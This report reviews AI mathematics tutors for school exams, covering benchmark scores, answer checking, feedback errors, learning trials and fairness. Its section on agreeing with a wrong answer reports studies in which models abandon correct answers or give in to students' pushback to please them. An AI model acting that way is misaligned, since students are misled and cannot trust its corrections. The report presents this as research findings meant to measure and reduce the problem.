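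Some scores don't correspond to a whole number of questions or papers. O1-preview's 87 percent for 2019 would be 43.5 questions out of 50, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 51 percent on whole papers would be 25.5 papers. Averaging over repeated runs could explain this, since 43 right answers in one run and 44 in another average to 87 percent, but the V-MATH paper doesn't mention repeated runs. Outlook Business reported marks of 314.4 and 308.4 for AI models on JEE Advanced, India's engineering entrance exam, in an article that also mentions five sampled tests. Both marks become whole numbers when multiplied by five, which is consistent with averaging over five tests.

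Averaging would not explain another oddity in the table of yearly scores, where 24 of the 25 models compared with V-MATH change by exactly the same amounts. Their scores rise one point from 2019 to 2020, then fall two, rise three and fall two. A hard year should lower every model's score, but not by the same number of points when their averages range from 55 to 86 percent. With only 50 questions a year, chance alone would typically shift each score by several points. It is hard to see how separate tests could have produced these numbers.

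A record listing each question with the model's answer, the official key and the mark would quickly resolve most of this uncertainty, but the V-MATH paper does not include one. Pyeon and colleagues' script saved the full response, the extracted answer and the official key for every question. Until Nguyen and colleagues release something similar, the safest reading is that V-MATH got roughly nine in ten questions right and that its whole-paper figure is too uncertain to rely on.

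### Checking an answer before the student sees it

Because an LLM's answers vary, a tutor can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose three solvers each get 92 percent of questions right and their errors are independent. At least two of them will be right with a probability of

$$0.92^3 + 3 \times 0.92^2 \times 0.08 = 0.779 + 0.203 = 0.982.$$

The vote cuts the error rate from 8 percent to just under 2 percent.

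Real solvers share some errors. Suppose the conversion step drops a symbol in 4 percent of questions, and all three solvers then correctly solve the wrong problem. If each solver is right on 92 percent of all questions, it must be right on 95.8 percent of the remaining ones. If the solvers' errors on those are independent, the majority is right on 99.5 percent of them, but on only 95.5 percent of all questions. If the three solvers always failed on the same questions, voting would leave accuracy at 92 percent.

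How well voting catches errors also depends on the question format. On a short-answer question, two solvers that go wrong independently will often enter different numbers, and the tutor holds the question back because they disagree. A true/false statement has only one wrong answer, so two mistaken solvers always agree and outvote the third. Voting is therefore least likely to reveal errors in Section II, where a student loses half a mark for misjudging a single statement.

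Asking the same model three times mostly catches errors that vary between attempts. A model from another company can also help catch consistent misreadings, but it needs to start from the original image, because it will probably make the same error if given the same faulty text.

Calculating with code is the most independent of these checks where it applies. On two probability questions in the CSAT paper, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a short program that listed all possible combinations and compared the count with its answer. This works well because counting cases does not depend on the formula the model used first. For the Moon item, though, a program would correctly compute 5,656.85 km but would not show whether to enter 5657 or 5.66.

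Pyeon and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through before answering. Its score rose from 82.6 to 100 points, but it used four to five times as many tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for. A tutor that draws on a stored question bank incurs this cost only once per question. When a student sends a screenshot of a question and needs an answer in seconds, the tutor could solve it twice and run more expensive checks only if the two answers differ.

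### When the exam changes

V-MATH's perfect score is a poor guide to the current exam because it comes from multiple-choice questions in the old format, mostly at the two easier levels, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Multiple choice also helps the solver. If it calculates 12 and the options are 3, 6, 9 and 18, the answer must be wrong and it can try again. Short-answer questions have no options to check against, and V-MATH scored almost ten points lower on them than on Section I.

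An exam can also become harder or easier while its format stays the same. In Vietnam, the average mathematics mark rose from 4.78 in 2025 to 5.65 in 2026, and the number of perfect scores rose from 513 to 4,208. Even people who know the exam well have trouble predicting such shifts. A commentator in Lao Động expected most 2026 marks to fall between 6 and 7, above the actual average. The commentator also noted that the paper separated stronger from weaker students mainly through real-life problems, which students have to turn into mathematics themselves. A tutor's accuracy on pure calculation would be a poor guide to how well it solves such problems.

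When the ministry revises its specification matrix, V-MATH's designers can load the new one without retraining the model. But the question bank and case memory will still be full of material from the old exam, so the system may keep retrieving solutions and study plans for topics or formats the exam has dropped. Developers would need to mark or remove the old material. They would also need to retest the tutor on questions in the new format and report that score separately, because a combined score can hide poor results on the new questions when most of the questions are old.

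Korea may soon need a much bigger adjustment. *AI cheating puts Korea's decades-old exam system under scrutiny* (Jung, 2026) reports that the National Education Commission has proposed considering written-response and essay questions for the CSAT, and that the president called for a swift overhaul in November 2026. The commission is also considering using AI to grade essay answers, according to *Korea considers using AI to grade CSAT essay answers* (Jung, 2026). The models that scored 450 this year only had to choose an option or give a number. Written answers would also earn marks for reasoning, so students would lose marks for repeating a tutor's faulty step even if the final result was right.

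## Step-by-step explanations that can be checked

A tutor can give the right answer with a faulty explanation. The student may then reuse the faulty step on another question and lose marks. Explanations are also harder to check than answers, because an official key lists only the final results.

People use the word "reasoning" for three things. A worked solution is the explanation that the student reads. A model's working, which researchers call its chain of thought, is the text it produces on the way to an answer, including any false starts. In a checked derivation, a program, another model or a person has confirmed that each step follows from the ones before it. A tutor can easily produce a worked solution without a checked derivation to support it.

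### Finding an answer and explaining it

An LLM can find an answer one way and explain it another. On a multiple-choice question, it might test each option in turn or recognise the question from a past paper in its training text. It can then write out the textbook method, because solutions usually look like that. The method may be sound, and a student can learn from it. But a developer investigating why the tutor failed on a similar question cannot assume that the model used it.

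The asymptote question, for example, requires the student to read a graph. V-MATH's solution states only that the graph shows $y$ approaching 1/2 in both directions, so the asymptote is $y = 1/2$. A model that could not read the graph and guessed would write the same solution as one that read it correctly. If the solution also gave the coordinates of a point far out on the curve, a student could at least compare them with the graph.

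A model's working is a better but incomplete guide to how it reached an answer. A capable model can answer many school questions without writing any working, and the working it does write may leave out things that shaped the answer. For example, V-MATH's solver can draw on stored cases and past questions, so it may have adapted an old solution when a reader assumes it started from scratch. Saved working can help a developer find where a mistake began, but it does not prove the answer right, and its dead ends would confuse most students.

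### What V-MATH's solutions leave out

The V-MATH paper measures step completeness, or whether a solution includes every intermediate step that a standard solution requires. The system scored 82.1 percent with the best version of its memory and 77.3 percent without memory. The paper does not explain whether 82.1 percent of the solutions were complete or whether the average solution contained 82.1 percent of the required steps.

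If the score is the share of complete solutions, about four of the 22 solutions in an exam paper would lack a step. The solver answered 90.4 percent of questions correctly in what appears to be the same test, so at least 8 percent of questions would have a right answer with an incomplete solution. On either reading, the score measures whether steps are missing, not whether they are correct, so a solution with every expected step could count as complete even if one of them was wrong.

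Experts also rated V-MATH's explanations 4.6 out of 5 on the 50 exam sets. They gave Mixtral 3.8, although it got more than one question in five wrong, so a model can get a fairly high average rating and still give many wrong answers.

The sample solutions show more clearly what is missing. In one true/false question, a meteorite flies in a straight line at constant speed from M(6, 20, 0) to N(−6, −12, 16), where one unit is 1,000 km and the Earth's centre is at the origin. The Earth's radius is 6,400 km, and observation stations can track objects up to 6,600 km above sea level. One of the four statements is that the meteorite first comes into range at (−3, −4, 12).

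V-MATH's solution gives the meteorite's path as $(6+3t,\ 20+8t,\ -4t)$ and the limit of the stations' range as the sphere $x^2+y^2+z^2 = 13^2$. It does not explain that 13 is the Earth's radius plus the height of the range, 6.4 + 6.6. A student who used 6.6 as the sphere's radius would find that the meteorite never comes into range, because its closest approach to the Earth's centre is about 8.9 units, and the solution would not help that student find the mistake.

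Substituting the path into the sphere's equation gives

$$89t^2 + 356t + 267 = 0,$$

so $t$ is −1 or −3. The corresponding points are (3, 12, 4) and (−3, −4, 12). It is tempting to assume that $t$ increases as the meteorite flies, which would make −3 the earlier time and the statement true. But the chosen formula runs backwards along the path, with $t = 0$ at M and $t = -4$ at N. The meteorite enters the range at (3, 12, 4), and the statement is false. V-MATH gets this right by showing that the other point is three times as far from M, but it does not warn the student about the direction of $t$. A student who falls into this trap and judges the other three statements correctly loses half a mark.

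The playground solution has a similar gap. It calculates the area of the flower beds as

$$4\int_0^{30}\left(20 - \frac{x^2}{45}\right)dx = 1600,$$

without explaining the 4. Each integral covers half a bed, and there are two beds. If the solver had overlooked one of them, the 4 would have been a 2, and the rest of the solution would have looked just as convincing. A diagram accompanies the solution and may make the factor clear, but a short sentence would do so for every reader.

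The stray instruction to choose option B appears in the printed version of this solution but not in V-MATH's data record. A checker that read only the data record would have missed it, so developers need to check the text that students see.

Sometimes a solution includes more than it needs. One multiple-choice question asks students to compare the standard deviations of two sets of grouped data, where every frequency in the second set is double the corresponding one in the first. V-MATH calculates both standard deviations, gets 2.445 each time, and then adds a note that proportional frequencies give equal standard deviations. Only the note proves that the two are equal, since the calculations show agreement to just three decimal places. Relying on the note alone would also save a student several minutes in the exam.

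### Checking the steps

Different faults need different checks. The examples below come from V-MATH and VeriMath, though some of the mistakes are hypothetical.

| Fault | Check likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| A miscopied number in an equation | Substitution or symbolic algebra |
| A second valid answer left out | Symbolic algebra |
| A radius of 6.6 where it should be 13 | A second solver working from the original question |
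| "Choose B" in a question without options | A program that compares the text with the question format |
| A method outside the syllabus | A teacher |

**Substitution** means putting a result back into an equation to check whether the equation holds. Suppose a typo changed $356t$ to $35t$ in the meteorite solution but left everything after it unchanged. The final answers would still match the key, but the equation shown to the student would have no real solutions. Putting $t = -1$ into the faulty line gives 321 instead of 0, so even a simple program would detect the error.

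Substitution would also have caught the error in an early draft of VeriMath's question about the slope of a cubic curve. The slope was $-x^2/18$, and the student had to find where it equalled −3. The answer key was 2, where the slope is about −0.22. But substitution cannot show that a solution is the only one. In a later draft the key was −4, which passes the test, although 4 is equally correct. Both of the meteorite's values of $t$ also satisfy the equation, so substitution cannot show which comes first.

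Symbolic algebra programs can solve an equation completely, calculate an integral exactly, and test whether one line of a solution is equivalent to the next. A quicker way to check equivalence is to compare the two expressions at many different values of their variables. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, used a numerical test in a tutoring experiment so that their program would accept a correct equation in any equivalent form.

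These programs need formulas, and translating the solution's sentences into symbols can introduce mistakes. Rounding causes false alarms. V-MATH's solution sets the standard deviation equal to 2.445, but a strict program would reject that line because the value is actually 2.44491... Some valid steps also cannot be reversed. Squaring both sides of $\sqrt{x+2} = x$ leads to $x = 2$ or $x = -1$, but only 2 solves the original equation. A program that requires each line to be equivalent to the one before would reject the squaring, even if the solution later discards −1 correctly.

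Nor can an algebra program catch a wrong set-up. If a solver takes 6.6 as the radius, every later line will pass.

**Models that judge steps** can read both the question and the algebra, so they can also catch errors in the set-up. Nguyen and colleagues trace this approach to Cobbe and colleagues (2021), who trained models to rank whole solutions to grade-school problems, and Lightman and colleagues (2024), who used feedback on individual steps to make mathematical reasoning more reliable.

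VeriMath instructs a general model to accept an item only if every step is justified, and to report errors without repairing them. In one round of checks on the slope question, the model accepted the formula for the curve and its slope but rejected the answer, which showed where the error was. Checking accounted for about 38 percent of the tokens that each of the two models used per accepted item.

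The check still missed some faults. In VeriMath's drafts, teachers marked three missing or incorrect solution steps and two wrong answers. These counts are too small to give a reliable error rate, and current systems far surpass the small models used. But the counts suggest that a tutor's step errors can be about as common as its wrong answers, even after a check that covers both.

A strict judge can reject good solutions. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of sound lines, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 18 percent of good ten-line solutions. Over VeriMath's three checks, about 45 percent of such solutions would fail at least once. The system would then rewrite them, which can introduce new faults, as it did with the slope question. It would be safer to have a second judge confirm a flagged error before the system changes anything.

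A correct derivation can still be a poor explanation. Teachers rejected the VeriMath item about a plane for poor clarity, although all the numbers in its solution are correct. The solution takes one direction along a given line and another from a given point to that line, then calculates a third direction perpendicular to both, (−5, 2, 3).

The equation in the last step of that solution simplifies directly to $-5x + 2y + 3z = 0$, which is option C. The solution instead reverses the signs, without explanation, to reach option A, the answer in the key. Both options describe the same plane, so a student who followed the method correctly could choose C and be marked wrong.

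**Formal proof** gives the strongest guarantee. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes the problem and proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions and results it has already verified. The guarantee covers only the problem as written, so someone who translated the playground question with only one flower bed could get a valid proof of the wrong answer, 4000. Most school questions don't need a guarantee this strong, and few students could read the proof, so they would still need an ordinary worked solution.

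Nguyen and colleagues list improvements for future versions of VeriMath, including symbolic checks that an answer is unique, a verifier from a different model family, and checks of how formulas appear on screen. Together, these would address many of the faults in the samples. A teacher would still have to decide whether the method suits the syllabus and whether a student could follow it.

### What explanations do for learning

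A correct explanation can still harm learning if it arrives before the student has tried the question. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version limited to guidance avoided this harm, but, as Asher and colleagues note, students who used it learned no more than classmates who practised with a textbook and notes.

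An exam tutor should therefore ask for an attempt before it shows a full solution, and England also expects this of AI products in schools. It is less clear what the tutor should do after a wrong attempt. Asher and colleagues tested four kinds of feedback on 400 American adults, none of whom could write a correct equation for a rectangular enclosure with fencing on three sides. They practised three similar problems, such as one about a fence with a gate, and took a five-question test immediately afterwards.

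| Feedback during practice | Average practice time |
|---|---|
| The correct answer only | 6.8 minutes |
| The answer, with a generic explanation and diagram | 6.8 minutes |
| The same, plus two or three sentences about the person's own error | 7.3 minutes |
| Socratic tutoring, in which a model asks guiding questions | 13.3 minutes |

In the gate problem, one participant left out a whole side of the fence. The tutor first asked for the perimeter without a gate, then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it. The participant then reached the correct equation, $2x + 2y - 10 = 500$. Participants with this kind of tutoring corrected 64 percent of their errors during the conversation. If a participant had not succeeded after six replies, the tutor gave the answer.

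Socratic tutoring raised scores by 9 percentage points, or 0.24 standard deviations, compared with the two kinds of explanation. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit. The gain appeared only on the three questions that closely resembled the practice problems, and it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Participants who received Socratic tutoring also spent nearly twice as long practising, which may account for some of the gain. The test came straight after practice, so it does not measure how much they would remember in an exam weeks later.

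The study found no reliable advantage of explaining the answer over just showing it, and explanations of a person's own error worked no better than generic ones. The personalised sentences were added to the generic explanation, so they may have been redundant. People who received explanations or tutoring rated their feedback as more helpful than people who saw only the answer did. Students' ratings of a tutor's explanations are therefore weak evidence that the explanations help them learn.

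A teacher can check a generic explanation once, before any student sees it, because every student gets the same one. An AI tutor writes a personalised explanation on the spot, which leaves little time to check it. Unless better evidence shows that personalising helps, a stored generic explanation seems the safer choice.

Socratic tutoring is harder to check in advance, because each question depends on the student's last reply. In the experiment, nobody reviewed the messages before participants saw them, but the model had the correct equation and a prepared explanation to work from. An exam tutor could similarly give the model a checked derivation and leave it to choose and word each question.

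A wrong derivation would be especially damaging in this kind of conversation. If the tutor had 4000 as the answer to the playground question, it might keep questioning a student who had correctly found 3200 until the student dropped the second flower bed from the calculation. A careful reader of a full solution might notice a line that does not fit the rest, but a hint often contains just one step, so the student has nothing to compare it with.

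Students also have to use the help a tutor offers. Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, the learning platform Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. In each school, they randomly selected one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in existing remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades continued their usual remedial teaching, which included other practice software. Khanmigo gave hints and guiding questions instead of answers.

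The programme raised achievement by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. The estimate for students who took part throughout the second year was 0.14. Human tutoring programmes average about 0.3. Khan Academy without an AI tutor produces gains similar to the trial's, so Khanmigo may have added little. No group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial could not measure Khanmigo's separate effect.

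Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but few used it regularly. In the second year, half of the students wrote to Khanmigo in 17 percent or fewer of the practice sessions where they got something wrong. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The small gains therefore reflect how little students used the tutor more than how well its explanations teach.

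Some other trials have found larger effects. Oreopoulos and Low cite a gain of about 0.36 standard deviations in Ghanaian schools from two weekly sessions with Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. They also ran a small experiment in one class that varied whether students had to use an AI tutor after making a mistake. AI help improved accuracy on the next question, but the effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

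Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice, because students were not asking it for help. This fits with the results of Asher and colleagues, whose Socratic tutor also began the conversation. Starting automatically also makes a faulty explanation more harmful, since a tutor that steps in after every mistake will show that explanation to many students who never asked for help.

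## Marking answers, giving feedback, and whether students notice mistakes

A tutor that steps in after every mistake has to compare the student's answer with the key, try to work out what caused any error, and reply. A conventional program can do the comparison, and usually should, because it applies the same rule to every student. An LLM normally diagnoses the error and writes the reply, and it can get either wrong even when the marking is correct.

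### Comparing the answer with the key

On a multiple-choice question the program only compares two letters, so a wrong mark nearly always means the answer key is wrong. Scoring the true/false statements in Section II of Vietnam's paper needs more care. Even if it marked every statement correctly, a program that gave a quarter of a mark for each correct answer would award 0.75 for three correct answers, where the exam gives 0.5.

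An AI tutor can reject correct short answers or accept wrong ones even when its answer key is right. In V-MATH's question about the ball moved between two boxes, the answer is 0.6/7.6, or 0.0789..., which rounds to 0.08. If the system stores the unrounded number and demands an exact match, a student who correctly enters 0.08 gets no credit. The same can happen to a student who types 0,08 with a decimal comma.

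A safer way to prevent this is to round the answer key as the question instructs and require the same digits from the student, as the exam does. If the tutor instead accepts anything within 0.01 of the stored number, a student who cuts off the extra digits instead of rounding gets credit for 0.07, and will lose half a mark for the same habit in the real exam.

Equations are harder to mark because students can write the same one in many ways. The screening question in the experiment by Asher and colleagues also had two different correct equations. In the question, a farmer has 200 feet of fencing for a rectangular enclosure beside a river, and the river side needs no fence. The question does not specify whether $x$ or $y$ runs along the river, so $x + 2y = 200$ and $2x + y = 200$ are both correct. The marking program accepted either, in any equivalent form. If only one had been stored as the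 key, the program would have marked some correct answers wrong.

### Working out what went wrong

A wrong number often points to a particular mistake. For the playground question, where the correct answer is 3200, a tutor could use a list like this one.

| Student's answer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| 4000 | Subtracted one flower bed instead of two |
| 1600 | Gave the area of the beds instead of the playground |
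| 2400 | Treated each bed as a rectangle of 60 by 20 metres |

A student could also get 2400 by making two mistakes, treating the beds as rectangles and forgetting to subtract them. Two such rectangles cover 2,400 square metres, exactly half of the whole area, so the answer is the same with or without the subtraction. A tutor that sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the student made one mistake or two, so it should ask for the student's working.

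Comparing a student's working with a stored solution is risky because the student may have used a different valid method. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) describes a system that splits the job into stages and lets a lecturer supply some of the intermediate results. A version of it runs on Lambda Feedback, the mathematics homework platform at Imperial College London. An exam tutor could give its model a checked derivation in the same way, as long as the model's instructions make clear that other methods are allowed.

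There is fairly good agreement on what a good reply contains. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) gives people comparing tutors' replies a list of criteria. A reply should be factually correct, identify the mistake, address the misunderstanding behind it, and guide the student without giving away the final answer. It should not invent errors when the student's solution is correct.

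That last criterion is easy to break, because asking for the student's mistake in the prompt implies that there is one. Running the conventional comparison first helps, since the prompt can then include the mark, but the comparison does not show whether each line of the working is sound.

Replying with questions takes longer, but it doesn't necessarily discourage students. Participants who received Socratic tutoring from Asher and colleagues' system found the session more interesting and less frustrating than other participants did.

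### Agreeing with a wrong answer

Students often ask a tutor to confirm an answer they already have. An LLM may then agree with them when they are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. It probably comes partly from training on people's preferences, since people tend to like replies that agree with them.

In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) measured how a student's remarks affect AI models' answers, using 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. Five OpenAI models answered five versions of each question. One version only asked for the right answer. The other four added a remark in which a student might suggest a right or wrong option or hesitate between two.

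The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, got 68 percent right when the student offered no answer. Its accuracy fell to as low as about 53 percent when the student mentioned a wrong answer and rose to as high as about 83 percent when the student mentioned the right one. That gap was about 30 points, compared with about 8 points for GPT-4o, a larger model.

Arvin also counted how often each model changed its original answer after such a remark.

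| Model | Changed to an answer the student mentioned | Changed to another answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18.8% | 2.8% |

Some of these changes were improvements, because the student sometimes mentioned the right answer. GPT-4.1 followed students more often than the older GPT-4o did. On one question, GPT-4.1 nano gave the correct answer, B, a probability of 64 percent and C a probability of 21 percent. When the student asked whether the answer was C, the probability of C rose to 99 percent.

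All five models are old and had to reply with a single letter, without any working. Current models that reason before answering should do better on ordinary school mathematics. Arvin found that a student's remark had little effect where a model was already nearly certain. The danger is greatest where the model is unsure, which happens in an exam tutor when a graph is unreadable or a question is badly worded. A solver guessing whether a curve's asymptote is $y = 1/2$ or $y = -1$ could easily choose whichever one the student mentions.

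Newer models can also give way when a student argues. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 360 common misconceptions in six subjects, including mathematics. In each short dialogue, the student resists a correction by using advanced jargon out of context, appealing to notes or a teacher, or pleading not to be told they are wrong. The student's confidence also varies, which gives nine versions of each misconception. The score depends on how the tutor replies to this pushback.

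GPT-5.2 resisted jargon fairly well but gave in more often when the student appealed to authority or sympathy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave in to jargon. Kasneci and Kasneci do not present these results as typical of all tutors. Language models wrote the misconceptions, so real students may challenge a tutor in other ways. Scoring is also difficult because a gentle correction can look much like politely giving in, and the two judges sometimes disagreed.

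Kasneci and Kasneci accept the objection that a tutor should sometimes defer to the classroom. A student whose teacher counts 0 as a natural number is following a convention, and a tutor that insisted otherwise would only cause confusion. They count a reply as sycophantic only if it endorses or obscures a real misconception after the student has pressed for agreement.

A harder problem for an exam tutor is that its own key may be wrong. The tutor cannot distinguish a student who correctly insists on 3200 when the key is 4000 from one who is defending a misconception. A tutor built to stand firm would be more likely than a sycophantic one to keep rejecting the right answer. So when a student disputes a mark, a solver should work through the question again without seeing the key or the student's answer. If the result differs from the key, the tutor should withdraw the mark and pass the question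 to a teacher.

When a conventional program marks the answers, the mark is largely safe from sycophancy because the program never receives the student's arguments. The tutor can still wrongly agree with a student in the conversation afterwards, or on questions that students bring from elsewhere, for which it has no answer key.

### Errors in feedback on a mock exam

An AI tutor can give wrong feedback even when it has the right answers. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) studied a mock exam in introductory statistics at the University of Munich. Seventy students worked through up to 38 exercises and received feedback from GPT-4, a 2023 model that had the lecturers' solutions and scoring guidelines. Two of the researchers then checked all 2,389 feedback texts.

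They found at least one error in 167 texts (6.99 percent), an average of 2.4 faulty texts per student in a single mock exam. The rate was much higher for students who had answered incorrectly. The percentages in each row below are calculated from the study's counts and shares.

| Student's answer | Feedback texts | Texts with an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,151 | 30 | 2.6% |
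| Incorrect | 1,238 | 137 | 11.1% |

Some difference is expected, because there is more to explain when an answer is wrong. Still, about four in five faulty texts went to students who had just shown that they did not know the answer. The paper does not specify who decided which answers were correct. If the platform's own marks were used, some of the 137 may be right answers that GPT-4 wrongly rejected.

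The most common errors were these.

| Texts | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| 34 | GPT-4 used an earlier table, although the exercise had introduced a new one |
| 30 | It treated a yes/no variable, whether a household has children, as the number of children |
| 14 | It showed one formula for chi-squared, a measure of association, and explained a different one |
| 10 | It rejected 0.3021 euros as wrong because the stored solution read "30 cents" |
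| 8 | It confused ordered categories with unordered ones |
| 6 | It left out that one of two correlation measures suits ranked data |

The remaining errors included mistranslated words and a few invented details, such as birds and fish in a question about cats and dogs. Most of the larger groups of errors came from how the system handled its inputs, so better statistical knowledge would not have prevented them. The students who wrote 0.3021 euros gave a more precise answer than the solution GPT-4 used to mark them down.

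GPT-4's errors were also concentrated in a few exercises. It made none on 13 of the 38, and the two worst accounted for 64 of the 167 faulty texts. Without those two, the error rate would be about 4.6 percent. Nearly half the students got the same wrong explanation of the quartiles because the system kept referring to the old table. A lecturer who tested the exercise with a few sample answers beforehand would probably have noticed the mistake.

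### Failures in everyday use

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots under looser conditions than a mock exam, which has fixed questions and official solutions. College educators had set up the chatbots by writing instructions in plain language, and most ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The researchers analysed 900 conversations that the intended users, mainly students, held with 35 of these chatbots. They calibrated an LLM against human judgements, then used it to sort the failures into 29 types.

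| Failure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Skipped a step that the educator's instructions required | 53.8% |
| Overloaded the student with information or questions | 37.1% |
| Did not explain at the start what it could help with | 33.4% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% |

Skipped steps were more than five times as common as incorrect content. An exam tutor might show the solution without first asking for an attempt, or move on without checking the student's working. It could then fail to teach in the way the teacher intended even if everything it told the student was true. Liu and colleagues' other types of failure include confirming a wrong derivative, missing the error in a student's calculation, and repeating the same explanation after the student says they still don't understand it.

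The chatbots' users were adults, few of the chatbots taught mathematics or science, and five chatbots accounted for more than half of the conversations. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how a mathematics tutor would perform in a school. Liu and colleagues' remedy may transfer better to that setting. They added general instructions around each chatbot's original prompt, telling it to follow the required steps, explain its role and keep its replies manageable. In a trial with 200 college students and ten chatbots, the average number of targeted failures per conversation fell from 1.41 to 0.49.

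### Why the error rates differ so much

Published error rates for AI feedback range from a fraction of one percent to about half. Reviewers found factual errors in 5 of 3,617 messages that LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted for school students. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that three leading systems matched the human degree classification of psychology essays about half the time. Much of this range comes from differences in what researchers asked the models to do and how they counted errors.

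Marking an essay is different from checking a number because human markers also disagree about essays, so an AI grade that differs from one marker's grade is not always an error. The Cambridge researchers tested the systems on more than 750 essays and found that they often misjudged the best and worst ones. This matters much more for Korea's plans for AI-marked essay answers than for Vietnam's present exam, which has no essay questions.

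Studies also define errors differently. Herklotz and colleagues flagged anything that might mislead or confuse a student in a first statistics course, so an audit that counts only false statements would pass many of the texts they flagged. For example, GPT-4 mixed up two chi-squared formulas that were both valid, and leaving out those 14 texts would lower the rate from 7.0 to 6.4 percent.

The error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per message or per conversation. Half of the conversations in EduWild had seven messages or fewer, so a typical one contained three or four replies from the chatbot. If errors were independent, an error rate of about 3 percent per reply would put incorrect content in 10 percent of such conversations. The rate per conversation is closer to what a student experiences, but it makes the same performance look much worse than the rate per message.

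It also makes a large difference whether the system has the answer. GPT-4 had the official solutions in Munich. The models in Arvin's experiment did not, and they got between 16 and 32 percent of the questions wrong even when the student made no misleading remark. A developer who quotes an error rate for feedback should state the task, the model, the definition of an error, the unit, and whether the model had an answer key. V-MATH's accuracy figures cover solving questions and its experts' ratings cover explanations, so neither shows how often its feedback on a student's mistake is right.

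### Unequal feedback

An average error rate can also hide differences between students. In the Munich mock exam, students who had all answered a multiple-choice question correctly received different feedback. One was told only that the chosen options were right, another was also told why the remaining option was wrong, and a third got a short account of the concepts as well. Variation like this may be chance, but it is more serious if some groups of students consistently get less help.

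*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with five AI tutors on mathematics, physics and chemistry questions. Another model played the student, always with the same instructions. The main test changed only the tutor's description of the student, for example from a native English speaker to a student with another first language, so any consistent difference in the dialogues began with the tutor's response to that description. An LLM scored each reply on criteria such as whether it recognised the mistake, gave away the answer, or offered a next step the student could act on.

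Describing a student's language or immigration background led to larger gaps than describing their gender or family income. More capable tutors were not fairer. The smallest of the five models treated students most consistently, and the other four all showed wide gaps. Training a model specifically for teaching changed where the gaps appeared but did not remove them.

Some differences in feedback are fair. A student who is still learning the language of instruction may need simpler wording, but does not need the tutor to give away more answers or overlook more mistakes. Zhao and colleagues used a simulated student, so the effect on real learning is unknown. Developers can still easily act on the finding by leaving personal descriptions out of the prompt unless the tutor needs them. A student's messages may still reveal their first language, so developers also need to check the feedback across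 groups.

### Compared with human tutors

Cambridge University Press & Assessment found that teaching mathematics with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition, according to its December 2026 announcement, *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one of the AI tools struggled to give high-quality feedback. The researchers also warned that evidence is lacking for AI tutors, which the British government plans to provide for disadvantaged students.

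A separate experiment by Ennion and McLellan at the University of Cambridge suggests what human tutors add. Students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college worked on difficult mathematics questions in two 20-minute rounds. University of Cambridge's *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025) reports eight questions in total. The researchers randomly assigned each student to a human tutor, Khan Academy's AI tutor, or a web search engine with its AI features turned off. Both kinds of tutor gave hints but withheld the answers.

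Students with human tutors solved the most questions, according to 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. They also reported the largest drop in difficulty from the first round to the second. Students with the AI tutor reported making more effort in the second round than those with a human tutor. Afterwards, 19.2 percent of the AI group felt stressed, compared with 5.8 percent of the human-tutored group and 32 percent of those who searched the web.

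Those percentages correspond to 10 of 52 students, 3 of 52 and 16 of 50, so the gap in stress between the two kinds of tutoring is seven people at one college. Ennion attributes it to human tutors being better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting to them. Downes (2026) also suggests, in a commentary on the paper titled *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, that AI may simply offer a different kind of support.

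Most students who revise with an AI tutor in the evening don't have a human tutor they could use instead, so the web search group may be a fairer comparison for them. The AI group was less stressed than the web search group. But the results suggest that these students should not rely on the AI tutor to notice when they are lost. They may have to tell it, and look for another explanation if its next reply only repeats the last one.

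### Whether students notice mistakes

The errors do not seem to have troubled the Munich students much. Among those who took the mock exam and answered a later survey, 93 percent rated the feedback as useful. That rating may well be deserved, since most of the feedback was correct, but the rating did not show that some of the feedback texts were faulty.

Herklotz and colleagues separate errors that students can easily spot from those that they probably can't. Students will easily notice birds and fish in a question about cats and dogs. A student who wrote 0.3021 euros can see that 30 cents is the same amount, although an unsure student might conclude that the method was wrong. A beginner is unlikely to notice that a fluent explanation of ordered categories is false. Herklotz and colleagues expect errors like this to do the most lasting harm, especially because students are not used to being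 given false information in class.

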